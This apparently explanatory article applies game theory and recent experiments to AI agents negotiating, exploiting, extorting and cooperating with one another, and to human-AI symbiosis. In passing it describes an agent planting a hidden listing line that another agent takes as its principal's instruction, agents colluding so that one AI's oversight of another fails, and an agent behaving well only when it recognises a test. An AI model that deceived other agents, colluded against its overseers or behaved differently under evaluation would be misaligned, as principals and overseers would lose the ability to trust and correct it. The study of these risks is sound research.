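# Would AI systems manipulate and exploit one another, and would that help or harm human-AI symbiosis?

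## What does it mean for AI systems to exploit one another, or to live in symbiosis with people?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and can take actions such as sending messages, running code or spending money. As people and companies hand more of their business to agents, the agents increasingly meet each other in marketplaces, in negotiations and on shared computer networks. They may deal fairly with each other, cheat each other, or join forces against the people around them. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps predict which of these to expect, and since about 2023 experiments with real AI systems have added evidence. How AIs treat each other is part of a larger question, whether humans and AIs can maintain a close relationship that leaves both better off.

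### Two agents and a bicycle

Suppose Ana wants to buy a second-hand bicycle from Ben, and each has an AI agent negotiate the price. Ana and Ben are the principals, meaning the people or organisations the agents act for. Ana would pay up to $100, and Ben would accept anything above $60. A sale therefore creates $40 of value, and the price only determines how they split it. At $80 each gains $20, while at $62 Ana gains $38 and Ben gains $2.

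Something close to this case has already happened. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, 69 of the AI company's employees, each with a $100 budget, let its model Claude trade their belongings for them, and then exchanged the actual goods. Claude first interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, their target prices and their preferred negotiating style, according to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace* (2026).

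Suppose Ana's agent offers $62, refuses to move, and truthfully mentions an equally good bicycle on sale elsewhere for $75. This is ordinary hard bargaining. The other bicycle improves Ana's disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails. She could buy it and still come away $25 ahead, so she no longer has any reason to pay Ben more than $75. Having that option also strengthens her leverage, the ability to withhold something another party needs or to make that party worse off, because she now loses less by withholding her money. Ben may dislike the $62 offer, but he still gains by accepting it.

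Now suppose Ben's agent cuts its price by $5 every hour until someone buys, with no minimum. Ana's agent has worked this out and waits until the price reaches $45, so Ana gains $55 and Ben loses $15. This is exploitation, which means gaining at another party's expense by using its weakness, ignorance or predictability. The border with hard bargaining is blurry, because every negotiator uses what they know about the other side. One workable test is whether Ben, after watching the exchange, would want his agent repaired, which indicates exploitation, or would wish he had a better alternative, which indicates hard bargaining.

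Ben's agent might instead describe the bicycle as a newer model, or hide a line in the listing that Ana's agent mistakes for an instruction from Ana. Both are manipulation, which means changing what another party believes or does by bypassing or misleading its judgement. If Ana ends up paying $115, the manipulation has been a means of exploitation. But exploitation does not require manipulation, because the agent that waited for the price to fall did not lie or hide any instructions.

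Ben's agent could also flood the rival seller's agent with bogus enquiries until it can no longer answer real ones. This is sabotage, which means deliberately damaging another agent's work or ability to act. Sabotage destroys value, while a lopsided price only moves it from one party to another. Or the two sellers' agents could both refuse to sell for less than $95. This is collusion, which means cooperation among some agents that harms a third party. Ana is still $5 better off than if she bought nothing, but $20 worse off than at the $75 offered before. Whether this harms her depends on which alternative we compare it with. The same problem arises, with much larger stakes, when the parties are humanity and its AIs.

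In all these cases, the principal bears the loss rather than the agent. When Ben's agent sells for $45, Ben loses money. This can happen even when nothing malfunctions on the winning side. Alignment means the degree to which an AI's goals give weight to human interests, and it matters a great deal whose interests those are. An agent perfectly loyal to Ana gives Ben's interests no weight.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

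The survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most widely used classification of what can go wrong among AI agents. It sorts failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but fail to work together. To produce an example, the team trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, on different driving rules. One learned to pull over to the right for an ambulance, the other to the left. Either rule works if everybody follows it. Together, the two trained copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while models without this training failed in 2.

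Conflict between agents with different goals is defined here more broadly than in everyday use. It covers any outcome off the Pareto frontier, meaning that some other outcome would have made at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Wars and lawsuits qualify, and so does a bicycle sale that fails because Ana's agent holds out for $65 and Ben's for $95, when the sale would have left the two owners $40 better off in total. This can happen even when both agents act sensibly. Each is unsure of the other's limit and must weigh a better price against the risk of a refusal, so sometimes both hold out for too much. Conflict also arises if everyone's assistant books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later, because then nobody can get a table.

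Collusion is cooperation where people wanted competition. Price-fixing is the classic case, but Hammond and colleagues point out that collusion could also undermine AI safety. Many proposals for supervising advanced AI have one system check or challenge another, and they may fail if the two systems cooperate. Human colluders usually know what they are doing, but pricing software may learn that high prices are profitable without its developers intending it to collude.

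Better technology should prevent much miscoordination, since agents that communicate well can agree, for example, on which side of the road to drive on. But according to the survey, greater ability may lead to worse outcomes in cases of conflict and collusion, because those problems come from the agents' goals.

The survey has no separate category for exploitation. The $45 sale is on the Pareto frontier, because any price that was better for Ben would be worse for Ana. It is therefore not a conflict in the survey's sense, and with only two parties it is not collusion either. Hammond and colleagues treat extortion as a form of conflict and deception as something that can lead to failures, and they list "agentic inequality" among the ethical worries. But an economy of agents could avoid all three failures and still move money efficiently from people with weak agents to people with strong ones.

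Most of these dynamics had not yet emerged when the survey appeared in February 2025, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announced it. About a year later, Claude was trading the belongings of Anthropic's staff.

### From fig wasps to chatbots

Biologists argued for 130 years about whether symbiosis must benefit both sides, as the word suggests in everyday English. Albert Bernhard Frank coined "symbiotismus" in 1877 for the mutually helpful partnership in lichens, and a year later Anton de Bary defined symbiosis more loosely, as unlike organisms living together. De Bary's definition prevailed, and textbooks now apply the word to any close, long-term relationship between species, as *Structural plasticity in root-fungal symbioses* recounts. This definition also works for humans and AIs, whose symbiosis would be a close, lasting relationship that may benefit both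 or only one.

*A new lexicon in the age of microbiome research* divides symbiosis into subtypes by what happens to each partner's fitness. In mutualism both partners gain, in commensalism one gains and the other is unaffected, and in parasitism one gains while the other loses. A relationship can also change from one type to another. Some yucca moths descend from pollinators that stopped pollinating but went on laying eggs in yucca flowers, where their larvae eat the seeds. Some microbes have evolved the other way, from parasites into mutualists. *From friend to foe and back* gives both examples, which are reasons not to read too much into how well people and AI systems get along now.

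Biological fitness does not carry over neatly to humans and AIs, since leaving more offspring is not what makes a person's life, or an AI's work, go better. For them, mutualism has to mean a symbiosis that leaves each party better off than it would be if the other did not exist. This no-interaction baseline is easy to confuse with the disagreement point, which is what each party would have if the relationship broke down. An accountant who has left all the sums to software for twenty years may be helpless if the software vanishes tomorrow. Her disagreement point is then bad, but she could still be better or worse off than if the software had never been written, so dependence is poor evidence of benefit. It is harder to say what "better off" means for the AI, but the least committal answer is that it gets more of whatever its goals aim at.

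*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) is the classic statement of the idea in computing. Licklider's model was the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the wasp, and the wasp cannot eat without the tree, so he meant a very close form of mutualism. His case rested partly on a log he kept of his own working hours in 1957. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on tasks that prepared him to think, such as looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. He proposed that computers take over those tasks while people set the goals and judge the results.

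Licklider distinguished symbiosis from "humanly extended machines", in which engineers had tried to automate everything and kept human operators only for the jobs they couldn't automate. He did not expect the partnership to be permanent, because he thought machines would probably outdo the brain at most of its functions eventually. The period before then might last 10 years or 500. People would set the goals "at least in the early years".

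*Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?* (Hu-Bolz and Stovold, 2025) considers parasitism, a possibility that Licklider's fig tree analogy leaves out. Because asking a chatbot takes less effort than finding things out, a person could ask more often, get worse at finding things out, and then ask even more. Meanwhile, the chatbot would keep learning about the person and their surroundings. Hu-Bolz and Stovold built a mathematical model of this and simulated a user, a machine and an environment that influence one another over repeated rounds. In one set of 50 runs, they measured transfer entropy, which is roughly how much one party's past helps predict the other's next state. Information flowed strongly from user to machine and hardly at all the other way, which they call parasitic behaviour.

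The result is weaker than the title suggests. Hu-Bolz and Stovold set the machine's influence on the user to 0.1 in those runs, compared with 6 in the closely coupled ones, so the one-way flow was nearly built in. Also, a machine that learns from someone who loses nothing by it is a commensal, not a parasite. They acknowledge that they have not yet calibrated the simulation on real people. Their work provides a precise way to pose the question, which the subject badly needs, but it doesn't settle the question for ChatGPT.

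### The one-shot prisoner's dilemma

In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome, all things considered. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own, though the result can still be bad for every player.

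In the bicycle example, the agents have agreed on $80 and must now exchange the money and the bicycle at the same moment. They have no court to appeal to and no prospect of meeting again. Each agent can honour the deal or cheat. If both honour it, each gets 3 points, and if both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The first number in each cell of the table is the score for Ana's agent.

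| | Ben's agent honours | Ben's agent cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's agent honours** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ana's agent cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ben's agent honours the deal, Ana's agent gets 3 points for honouring it and 5 for cheating. If Ben's agent cheats, Ana's gets 0 for honouring the deal and 1 for cheating. Each agent scores higher by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by honouring the deal. This outcome is the game's only Nash equilibrium. An agent that switched to honesty alone would drop from 1 point to 0.

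In a single encounter, trusting the other side to be honest does not make honesty the better choice. Let *q* be the probability that the other side is honest. Honesty then earns 3*q* on average, and cheating earns 5*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 4*q*. The advantage of cheating is 1 + *q*, which is positive for every *q* and largest when the other side is certain to be honest.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives a gentler version of the dilemma in which Bill owns a blue cap and wants a red one, Rose owns a red cap and wants a blue one, and each does better by keeping their own cap whatever the other does. Any market for mutually beneficial exchange has to overcome or avoid this problem. Human markets do so with contracts, reputations and police.

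Changing the agents' goals would also make honesty the better choice. Suppose each agent added to its own points a fraction *w* of the other side's. Against an honest partner, it would score 3 + 3*w* for honesty and 5 for cheating, so honesty would win once *w* passed two thirds. Against a cheat, it would score 5*w* for honesty and 1 + *w* for cheating, so honesty would win once *w* passed one quarter. An agent with a *w* above two thirds would therefore be honest in both cases. But an agent that serves only its own principal has a *w* of zero, so perfect loyalty to its user leaves the dilemma unchanged.

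Real players do not always behave as the one-shot analysis predicts. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row, and the pair did not settle into constant cheating. The mathematician John Nash replied that this was not evidence about a single round. A repeated game is different because each player can reward or punish the other's earlier moves.

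### Why rivalry among AIs could cut either way

Cooperation in the table is not necessarily good behaviour, because the payoffs cover only the players. In the story that gave the game its name, the players are two bank robbers in separate cells, and "cooperation" means that both keep quiet and get token sentences. That is the best joint outcome for the robbers but a poor one for the bank. When the players are AIs, the payoffs may leave out the effects on most of humanity.

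AI systems that exploit each other could help people or harm them. A system that cannot trust its rivals has a reason to work with humans, who control things it might need, such as electricity, money and the courts. This gives people leverage, though it is unclear how long that would last once AIs could manage without human help. Rivalry between AIs also affects people who are not part of it. Ana gets a cheap bicycle if sellers' agents undercut one another, but she may not get one at all if they flood one another with bogus enquiries.

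Cooperation among AIs can also help or harm people. Agents that can make and keep promises would close the deal in seconds and spare Ana and Ben the failed sale and the cheating at the handover. But the same ability would let every seller's agent in town agree to hold the price at $95.

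## When does it pay one agent to exploit another?

Cheating was worthwhile in the bicycle exchange because the two agents would never meet again. Suppose instead that Ana and Ben are both dealers, and that their agents trade every week for the same points as before: 3 each if both honour the deal, 1 each if both cheat, and, if only one cheats, 5 for the cheat and 0 for the other. An agent that cheats this week may now lose points next week as a result, so its best choice depends on how much next week matters.

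### The weight on the future

Let *δ* be the value of a point next week relative to a point today. At *δ* = 0.9, a point next week is worth 0.9 points today, and a point in two weeks is worth 0.81. A low *δ* can mean that an agent is impatient or that the trading will probably stop soon.

Suppose each agent honours every deal until the other cheats, and from then on cheats for ever. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. Against it, permanent honesty is worth 3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² + …, which sums to 3/(1 − *δ*). Cheating brings 5 points now and 1 in every later week, which is worth 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Honesty is therefore at least as good when

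3/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*δ*, so *δ* must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At *δ* = 0.9, honesty is worth 30 points and cheating 14. At *δ* = 0.3, honesty is worth 4.3 and cheating 5.4.

The threat is credible, because once both agents are cheating, neither gains by being the only one to stop. Milder punishments deter cheating only if agents are more patient. Under tit-for-tat, which copies the other side's last move, a cheat can restore cooperation after one bad week. It then gets 5 and 0 over two weeks instead of 3 and 3, and is better off whenever *δ* is below two thirds. Slow detection also makes cheating harder to deter. If Ben's agent takes an extra week to notice, Ana's agent collects 5 points twice, and the threshold under grim trigger rises from 0.5 to about 0.71.

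All this assumes that nobody knows which trade will be the last. If both agents know that they will trade exactly ten times, cheating in the tenth trade carries no penalty, so both cheat then. Honesty in the ninth trade therefore can't secure honesty in the tenth, so both cheat in the ninth too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier trade. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains that mutual cheating is the only equilibrium for any known number of rounds. An agent that can return under a new name is similarly tempted to cheat, because it escapes punishment.

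Patience makes honesty possible but doesn't guarantee it. The folk theorem covers games that repeat without a known end, between players who can see each other's moves. In these games, a Nash equilibrium can give sufficiently patient players any average payoffs the game can produce, as long as each player gets more than the minimum the others could hold it to. In the weekly trade that minimum is 1 point, since an agent can always secure that much by cheating. People often cite only the encouraging part of the theorem, that repetition can establish cooperation, as *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* does.

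Many bad outcomes also meet the conditions. Suppose Ana's agent cheats every second week while Ben's agent honours every deal, and both cheat permanently if either departs from this pattern. Ana's agent averages 4 points a week and Ben's 1.5. Once *δ* passes about 0.84, Ben's agent does better by accepting this than by cheating, which would leave it with 1 point in every later week. So patience can support exploitation as well as honesty. Constant mutual cheating also remains an equilibrium, however patient the agents are.

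### Extortion, and how to resist it

That lopsided pattern works only if both agents expect it. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can impose an unfair split alone, with a strategy that remembers only the previous round. They call these zero-determinant strategies, after a step in the algebra. An extortionate one keeps the extortioner's gain, measured above the 1 point of mutual cheating, at a fixed multiple of the victim's gain. This multiple is the extortion factor. Press and Dyson's example with a factor of 3 works like this:

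| What happened last week | Chance that the extortioner honours the deal |
|---|---|
| Both honoured it | 11/13 (85%) |
| Only the extortioner honoured it | 1/2 (50%) |
| Only the victim honoured it | 7/26 (27%) |
| Both cheated | 0 |

The victim's best reply is to honour every deal. Let *h* be the share of weeks in which the extortioner also honours the deal. The extortioner switches from honesty to cheating with probability 2/13 and back with probability 7/26. In the long run it must switch equally often in each direction, so *h* × 2/13 = (1 − *h*) × 7/26, which gives *h* = 7/11. The extortioner therefore averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 3.73 points, while the victim averages 3 × 7/11 = 1.91. Their gains above 1 point are 2.73 and 0.91, a ratio of three to one. Two honest agents would have averaged 3 points each.

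The victim complies because any other response would earn it less. Press and Dyson simulated players that kept adjusting their play to raise their scores, without considering that the extortioner might react. All of them ended up giving the extortioner its maximum score. But as the extortion factor grows, the extortioner's average score approaches 4.33 and the victim's falls towards 1, where the victim no longer has a reason to comply.

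A victim that thinks further ahead can refuse by cheating every week. Both then end up with 1 point a week, which is 0.91 less for the victim and 2.73 less for the extortioner. An extortioner that can change its strategy then has a reason to offer better terms. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. But if the extortioner won't change its strategy, refusing lowers the victim's score without getting it better terms.

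People do refuse to give in to extortion. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 students each play 60 rounds against a computer program, without telling them what they were facing. Half played an extortionate program and half a generous one. The extortionate programs earned more than their human partners, but the students cooperated with them in only 34 per cent of rounds, against 68 per cent with the generous programs. As a result, the generous programs earned over 18 per cent more than the extortionate ones. Extortioners also do badly against their own kind, because they end up cheating each other.

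Extortion works better when resistance looks useless. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that extortion did better than generosity when the games were long enough and people knew that their opponent was a computer. Unequal power also helps. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, among players in a stronger position than their partners, extortioners earned 27.1 cents and the others 22.1, while the extortioners' partners earned only 16.1. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people could extort one another only where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. Where it was not, their attempts broke down cooperation. An AI agent may therefore be a better extortioner than a person if others can see that it cannot relent.

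### When both sides learn

The victims in Press and Dyson's simulations learned from experience, but they treated the extortioner as a fixed part of their surroundings. Opponent shaping means learning while accounting for how your own moves affect what your opponent learns. Against a naive learner, which doesn't do this, an agent that shapes its opponent often scores highest through extortion.

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when both sides can do this. The agents, small neural networks trained at Google, played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. They played half of their games against another learning agent and half against a simple fixed strategy drawn at random, without being told which. The learning agents ended up cooperating with each other.

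To find out why, the team trained the agents in stages. An agent trained only against the fixed strategies learned to work out which one it was facing and adapt within a single game. The team then froze that agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. Finally, the team trained two of these extorting agents against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, first within single games and then, with further training, in how it played from the start. The agents ended up cheating each other in two other versions of the experiment, one without the fixed strategies and one in which the team told the agents whom they were facing.

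Exploitation can lead to cooperation, but it did so here under narrow conditions. The two agents were equally matched, and both could adapt. They cooperated because each was vulnerable to the other, and a much stronger agent would not be vulnerable to a weaker one in this way. The frozen agent never escaped the extortion because it could not retrain. With a second training method, a newcomer scored about 1.25 points a round against its frozen victim. It would have earned only 1 from mutual cooperation, so it had no reason to stop. Some pairs of extortioners trained by this method cooperated at first but later went back to cheating. The networks were also tiny compared with language models, and they played only one game.

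### Why good deals fail when agents hide what they know

Agents can also miss a worthwhile trade without anyone cheating. Suppose Ben will sell his bicycle for anything above $60, and Ana values it at either $100 or $70. Only her agent knows which, and Ben's agent thinks the two are equally likely. Ben's agent names one price, and Ana's agent accepts if it is no higher than her value. Asking for $70 always produces a sale and gains Ben $10. Asking for $100 produces a sale half the time and gains him $40 when it does, for an average of $20. His agent therefore asks for $100, and half the time a sale that would have created $10 of value falls through.

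If Ana's value is $70, her agent could say so. But it would have a reason to say the same if her value were $100, so Ben's agent has no reason to believe it. If *p* is the probability that Ana's value is $100, the high price earns $40*p* on average and the low price earns $10, so Ben's agent should ask for $100 whenever *p* is above one quarter.

Letting Ana's agent name the price would fix this example, since it could offer a little over $60. But there is no general fix when both sides' limits are private. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if the two limits vary independently over continuous ranges that overlap, no voluntary bargaining procedure can guarantee every worthwhile sale without an outside subsidy. Agents that could prove their limits, perhaps by letting each other read their code, would avoid the problem. Ana might not want her agent to prove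 that she would pay $100, though, because the seller could then demand that much.

### How language models actually play

Language models learn from human writing and take their instructions in words, so they may not play as the theory predicts. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, most of them ten rounds long, and labelled the moves with neutral letters. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. These rates are not fully comparable, because Opus and eight other leading models played only against fixed programs, while the cheaper models also played each other. But GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2.1 per cent of the time even when its opponent had just cooperated, so the difference in opponents cannot explain most of the gap.

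The models knew which round was the last, so in theory they should have cheated throughout. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine, and never in round ten. Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in round ten, which makes it easy to exploit for an opponent that waits until the last round to cheat. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B rewarded exploitation, cooperating more often after its opponent cheated (22 per cent) than after its opponent cooperated (14 per cent).

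These habits changed quickly between versions. Among OpenAI's smallest models, cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent. A company that upgrades its agent may get a very different negotiator, and the scores are a poor guide to how later models will behave.

Knowing when the game would end had a larger effect in a harsher game. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini chose each round between attacking and doing nothing. The first attack ended the game, so nobody could retaliate. With two agents and no stated end, 65 per cent of games ended in an attack. The share rose to 100 per cent when the two agents knew there would be exactly ten rounds. It was 81 per cent with three agents, and 42.5 per cent with two agents that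 could send each other messages.

#### What the prompt does

A researcher's instructions to a model can easily determine the result. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) gives an extreme case, a prompt that tells the model cheating is a great strategy. The two games in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) have a subtler version of this problem.

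In their network game, copies of Google's Gemini Pro bid for capacity, and each received a share in proportion to its bid. If two agents each value the whole capacity at 2, both bid 0.5 in the Nash equilibrium and each makes a profit of 0.5. If both bid 0.1 instead, they get the same shares but each makes 0.9. When the prompt told the agents to consider only the current round, they settled on the Nash equilibrium. They approached the best joint result with a prompt that came close to giving them the strategy, since it explained why low bids help everyone, suggested a low bid as a signal, and advised punishing anyone who took advantage.

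The second game was a Cournot game, in which firms choose how much to produce. Each of two agents picked a quantity, and each unit earned 15 minus the total quantity. The Nash equilibrium is 5 each, for a profit of 25 each, and the best joint result is 3.75 each, for a profit of 28.1 each. Both agents began at 5. One dropped to 4 in the second round, the other followed, and by the fifth round both had reached 3.75. When the experimenters made the opponent raise its output to 5.625, the agent retaliated with 5. It returned to 3.75 once the opponent cut back to 2.5. Cooperation faded near the end, and in the last round the agent played its selfish best reply.

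Repeated-game theory would suggest roughly this result, except for the cooperation so close to a known end. A lone cheat in this game earns 31.6, so grim trigger would sustain the joint optimum if *δ* is at least (31.6 − 28.1)/(31.6 − 25), or about 0.53. If the agents are sellers, though, their cooperation is collusion at their customers' expense.

Cooperation failed when several agents could see only the total quantity, not each other's choices. It also gave way abruptly to selfish play when the agents' valuations differed widely. Yao and colleagues found that agents who did not know each other's valuations assumed these matched their own, which is a poor assumption in exactly the cases where private information causes problems.

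#### Messages without commitment

Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that are not binding and do not directly change anyone's payoff. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) tested it on four small models, one each from the Qwen, Falcon, Granite and Gemma families, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). They ran 19,200 ten-round pairings across four games, including the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and described each game in six ways, such as a business deal or a team project. In half the pairings, each agent sent a one-sentence message before every round.

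The agents changed their move from one round to the next 63.8 per cent of the time without messages and 18.9 per cent of the time with them. Mutual cooperation also rose with messages, by 26 to 30 percentage points depending on the game, so the agents were not just cheating more consistently.

Much of this may not have been strategy. Without messages, Qwen switched its move every round in 91.5 per cent of its runs, and it alternated even in a game where cooperating is better whatever the other side does. In a follow-up test on Qwen, irrelevant filler text produced more than half of the steadying effect of a real message. The benefit ranged from 83 percentage points for Qwen to 8 for Falcon, and in five cases, all with social or team descriptions, messages made play less steady. Chupilkin's result suggests that messages can help larger models too, but it comes from a different game and measures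 attacks, not steadiness.

#### A resource too small for everyone

Agents can also harm each other without intending to. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) ran 43 trials in which three or four agents, unable to communicate, decided each round whether to request one unit of a scarce resource, such as electricity. An agent gained a point if it requested a unit when there was enough to meet demand, or if it made no request when there was not. Otherwise it lost a point.

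With four agents and two units, a group of larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the system in 72.5 per cent of rounds. Smaller models from the same three companies did so in 53.8 per cent. If each agent had flipped a coin to decide whether to request a unit, three or four would have requested one, overloading the system, with a probability of 5/16, or 31.25 per cent. Requesting a unit in every round did not reliably help an agent, as three agents did so and never got one.

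Mori and Johnson suspect that similar agents notice the same patterns and request units at the same time, and that larger models do this more. They also warn that personality prompts and methods of adding randomness varied between runs, so the groups differed in more than size. Some of the overloads in their data may have a simpler explanation. In one group of agents with optimistic personalities, the choices were almost uncorrelated, and each agent requested a unit in nearly every round.

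That personality came from two short sentences in the prompt. With three agents and one unit, optimists overloaded the system in 89 per cent of rounds, while agents prompted to be cautious and avoid crowds did so in 25 per cent. This 64-point gap is more than three times the difference between the larger and smaller models.

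## Do copying, readable code and firm commitments make AIs better at cooperating?

The agents in these experiments had to guess what the other side would do, much as people must. Software may have other options. An agent could show another agent the code that will make its decision, two agents could be copies of one model, or an agent could commit to an action it cannot undo. Any of these might make the bicycle exchange safe even if the agents never meet again, but they could also support collusion and threats.

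### Reading each other's code

In the one-shot exchange, two honest agents get 3 points each and two cheats get 1 each, while a lone cheat gets 5 and its victim 0. Suppose Ana and Ben each submit a program, and each program receives the other's source code before it chooses. Ana's program is "If your code is identical to mine, honour the deal; otherwise cheat." If Ben submits the same program, both honour the deal and get 3 points. If he submits anything else, Ana's program cheats and he gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching programs, so honesty is now a Nash equilibrium. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this idea, called program equilibrium, in 2004.

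This works because Ben's choice of program affects what Ana's program does, whereas in the ordinary dilemma his move cannot affect hers. But two programs that always cheat are also in equilibrium, and so are many arrangements that favor one side. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) notes that commitments of this kind have their own folk theorems, much like the one for repeated games. So readable code, like repetition, makes fair dealing possible but does not ensure it.

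Ana's program is also fragile. As *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out, it won't cooperate with an agent that behaves identically but is formatted differently or written in another programming language. One extra space in Ben's copy would be enough to prevent cooperation.

#### Replacing identical code with a proof

A more robust program searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will honour the deal with it. It honours the deal if it finds one and cheats otherwise. If its proof system proves only true statements, no other program can exploit it, because it will never find a proof that a program will honour the deal when that program will actually cheat.

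Two such programs will honour the deal with each other if they can search long enough for a proof, even if their code looks different. This may seem circular, since each needs proof about the other first. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, explains why it works. If a system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be "both programs honour the deal". If there is a proof of P, both programs will find it and honour the deal, which makes P true. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P. Both programs then find that proof and honour the deal.

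Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, checked this result by computer, along with some less reassuring ones. If a program honours the deal unless it can prove that the other side will cheat, two copies of it cheat each other, even though it sounds more trusting. The argument is the same as before, with "honour" and "cheat" swapped throughout. When this program meets the one that demands proof of honesty, it honours the deal and gets cheated.

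These programs are far from being usable in real negotiations. Searching through every possible proof would take too long, so Duclaux and colleagues worked out mathematically what the programs would do instead of running them. It is also much harder to prove things about a language model than about a few lines of logic.

#### When agents see only part of the code

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated eight programs that received only partial information about their opponents. They measured transparency as the share of a program's uncertainty about its opponent that this information removed. In one set of simulations, each program cooperated only if it was at least 80 per cent sure that it was facing a program it would cooperate with. At a transparency of 0.47, the programs cheated each other in every equilibrium. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population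 reached it. Programs that needed to be only 50 per cent sure cooperated at 0.14 and above, while those that needed to be certain cooperated only at full transparency. The single sharp threshold depends on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic, but full cooperation at high transparency does not.

Another theorem in the same work matters more in practice. It shows that transparency leaves the players in the ordinary dilemma if both can change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees. Ben could show Ana a cooperative program and run a different one, or his agent could behave well only when it recognises a test. Ana needs assurance that Ben's agent will run the code she reads.

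A human overseer might not always welcome the resulting cooperation between AIs. If two agents are supposed to report each other's misconduct, cooperation between them is collusion, and greater transparency between them makes it easier.

#### Language models as readers and writers of strategies

Language models can read strategies written as code fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed 12 models the code of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88 per cent correct when the programs' names were hidden and 84 per cent when nearly every name in the code was scrambled.

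Honesty can be worthwhile even if the reader sometimes misjudges programs. Suppose Ana's agent judges Ben's program correctly with probability *a*, and honours the deal only if it judges the program honest. An honest program then earns Ben 3*a* on average, and a cheating one earns *a* + 5(1 − *a*). Honesty earns more once *a* exceeds 5/7, or about 71 per cent. At 88 per cent, an honest program earns 2.64 points and a cheating one 1.48. But Ben would have a reason to write code that fools the reader, whereas the programs in this test came from a public library and weren't written to do that.

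Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested deliberate deception in a second experiment. Agents running the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other, and rewrote them nine times after seeing the opponent's previous code. Agents told to deceive sometimes wrote code designed to mislead its reader, but they did not do substantially better than their opponents. Agents told to avoid deception and exploitation concentrated on defending themselves, and lost only moderately to the others.

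This result is hard to attribute to readable code because each match lasted ten rounds, so the programs could also reward and punish earlier moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents moved towards simple strategies like tit-for-tat, and their programs used the opponent's code less after the first version. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether reading each other's code could help language models cooperate when they interact only once.

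People cannot publish their own source code, but they can take part through something that acts for them. Duclaux and colleagues also count company bylaws and government constitutions as "programs", and Ana could submit an agent or an automatic contract. Humans can therefore join such agreements for any decision they are willing to delegate. The submitted code would not reveal the decisions Ana keeps for herself, such as whether to cancel the payment afterwards. She would probably also need an AI to tell her what Ben's code does, and would have to trust its explanation.

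### Dealing with a copy

Suppose Ana and Ben use the same model, and their agents are exact copies with the same information and symmetrical instructions, so they must make the same choice. Either both honour the deal and get 3 points each, or both cheat and get 1 each. Each agent can reason that if it honours the deal, its copy will too. By this argument, it should honour the deal even if cheating goes unpunished and neither agent can read the other's code.

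Honesty can be the better choice even if the two agents don't always match. If the other agent makes the same choice with probability *r*, an honest agent can expect 3*r* points and a cheat can expect *r* + 5(1 − *r*). Honesty scores higher when *r* exceeds 5/7, the same threshold as for the reader of Ben's program.

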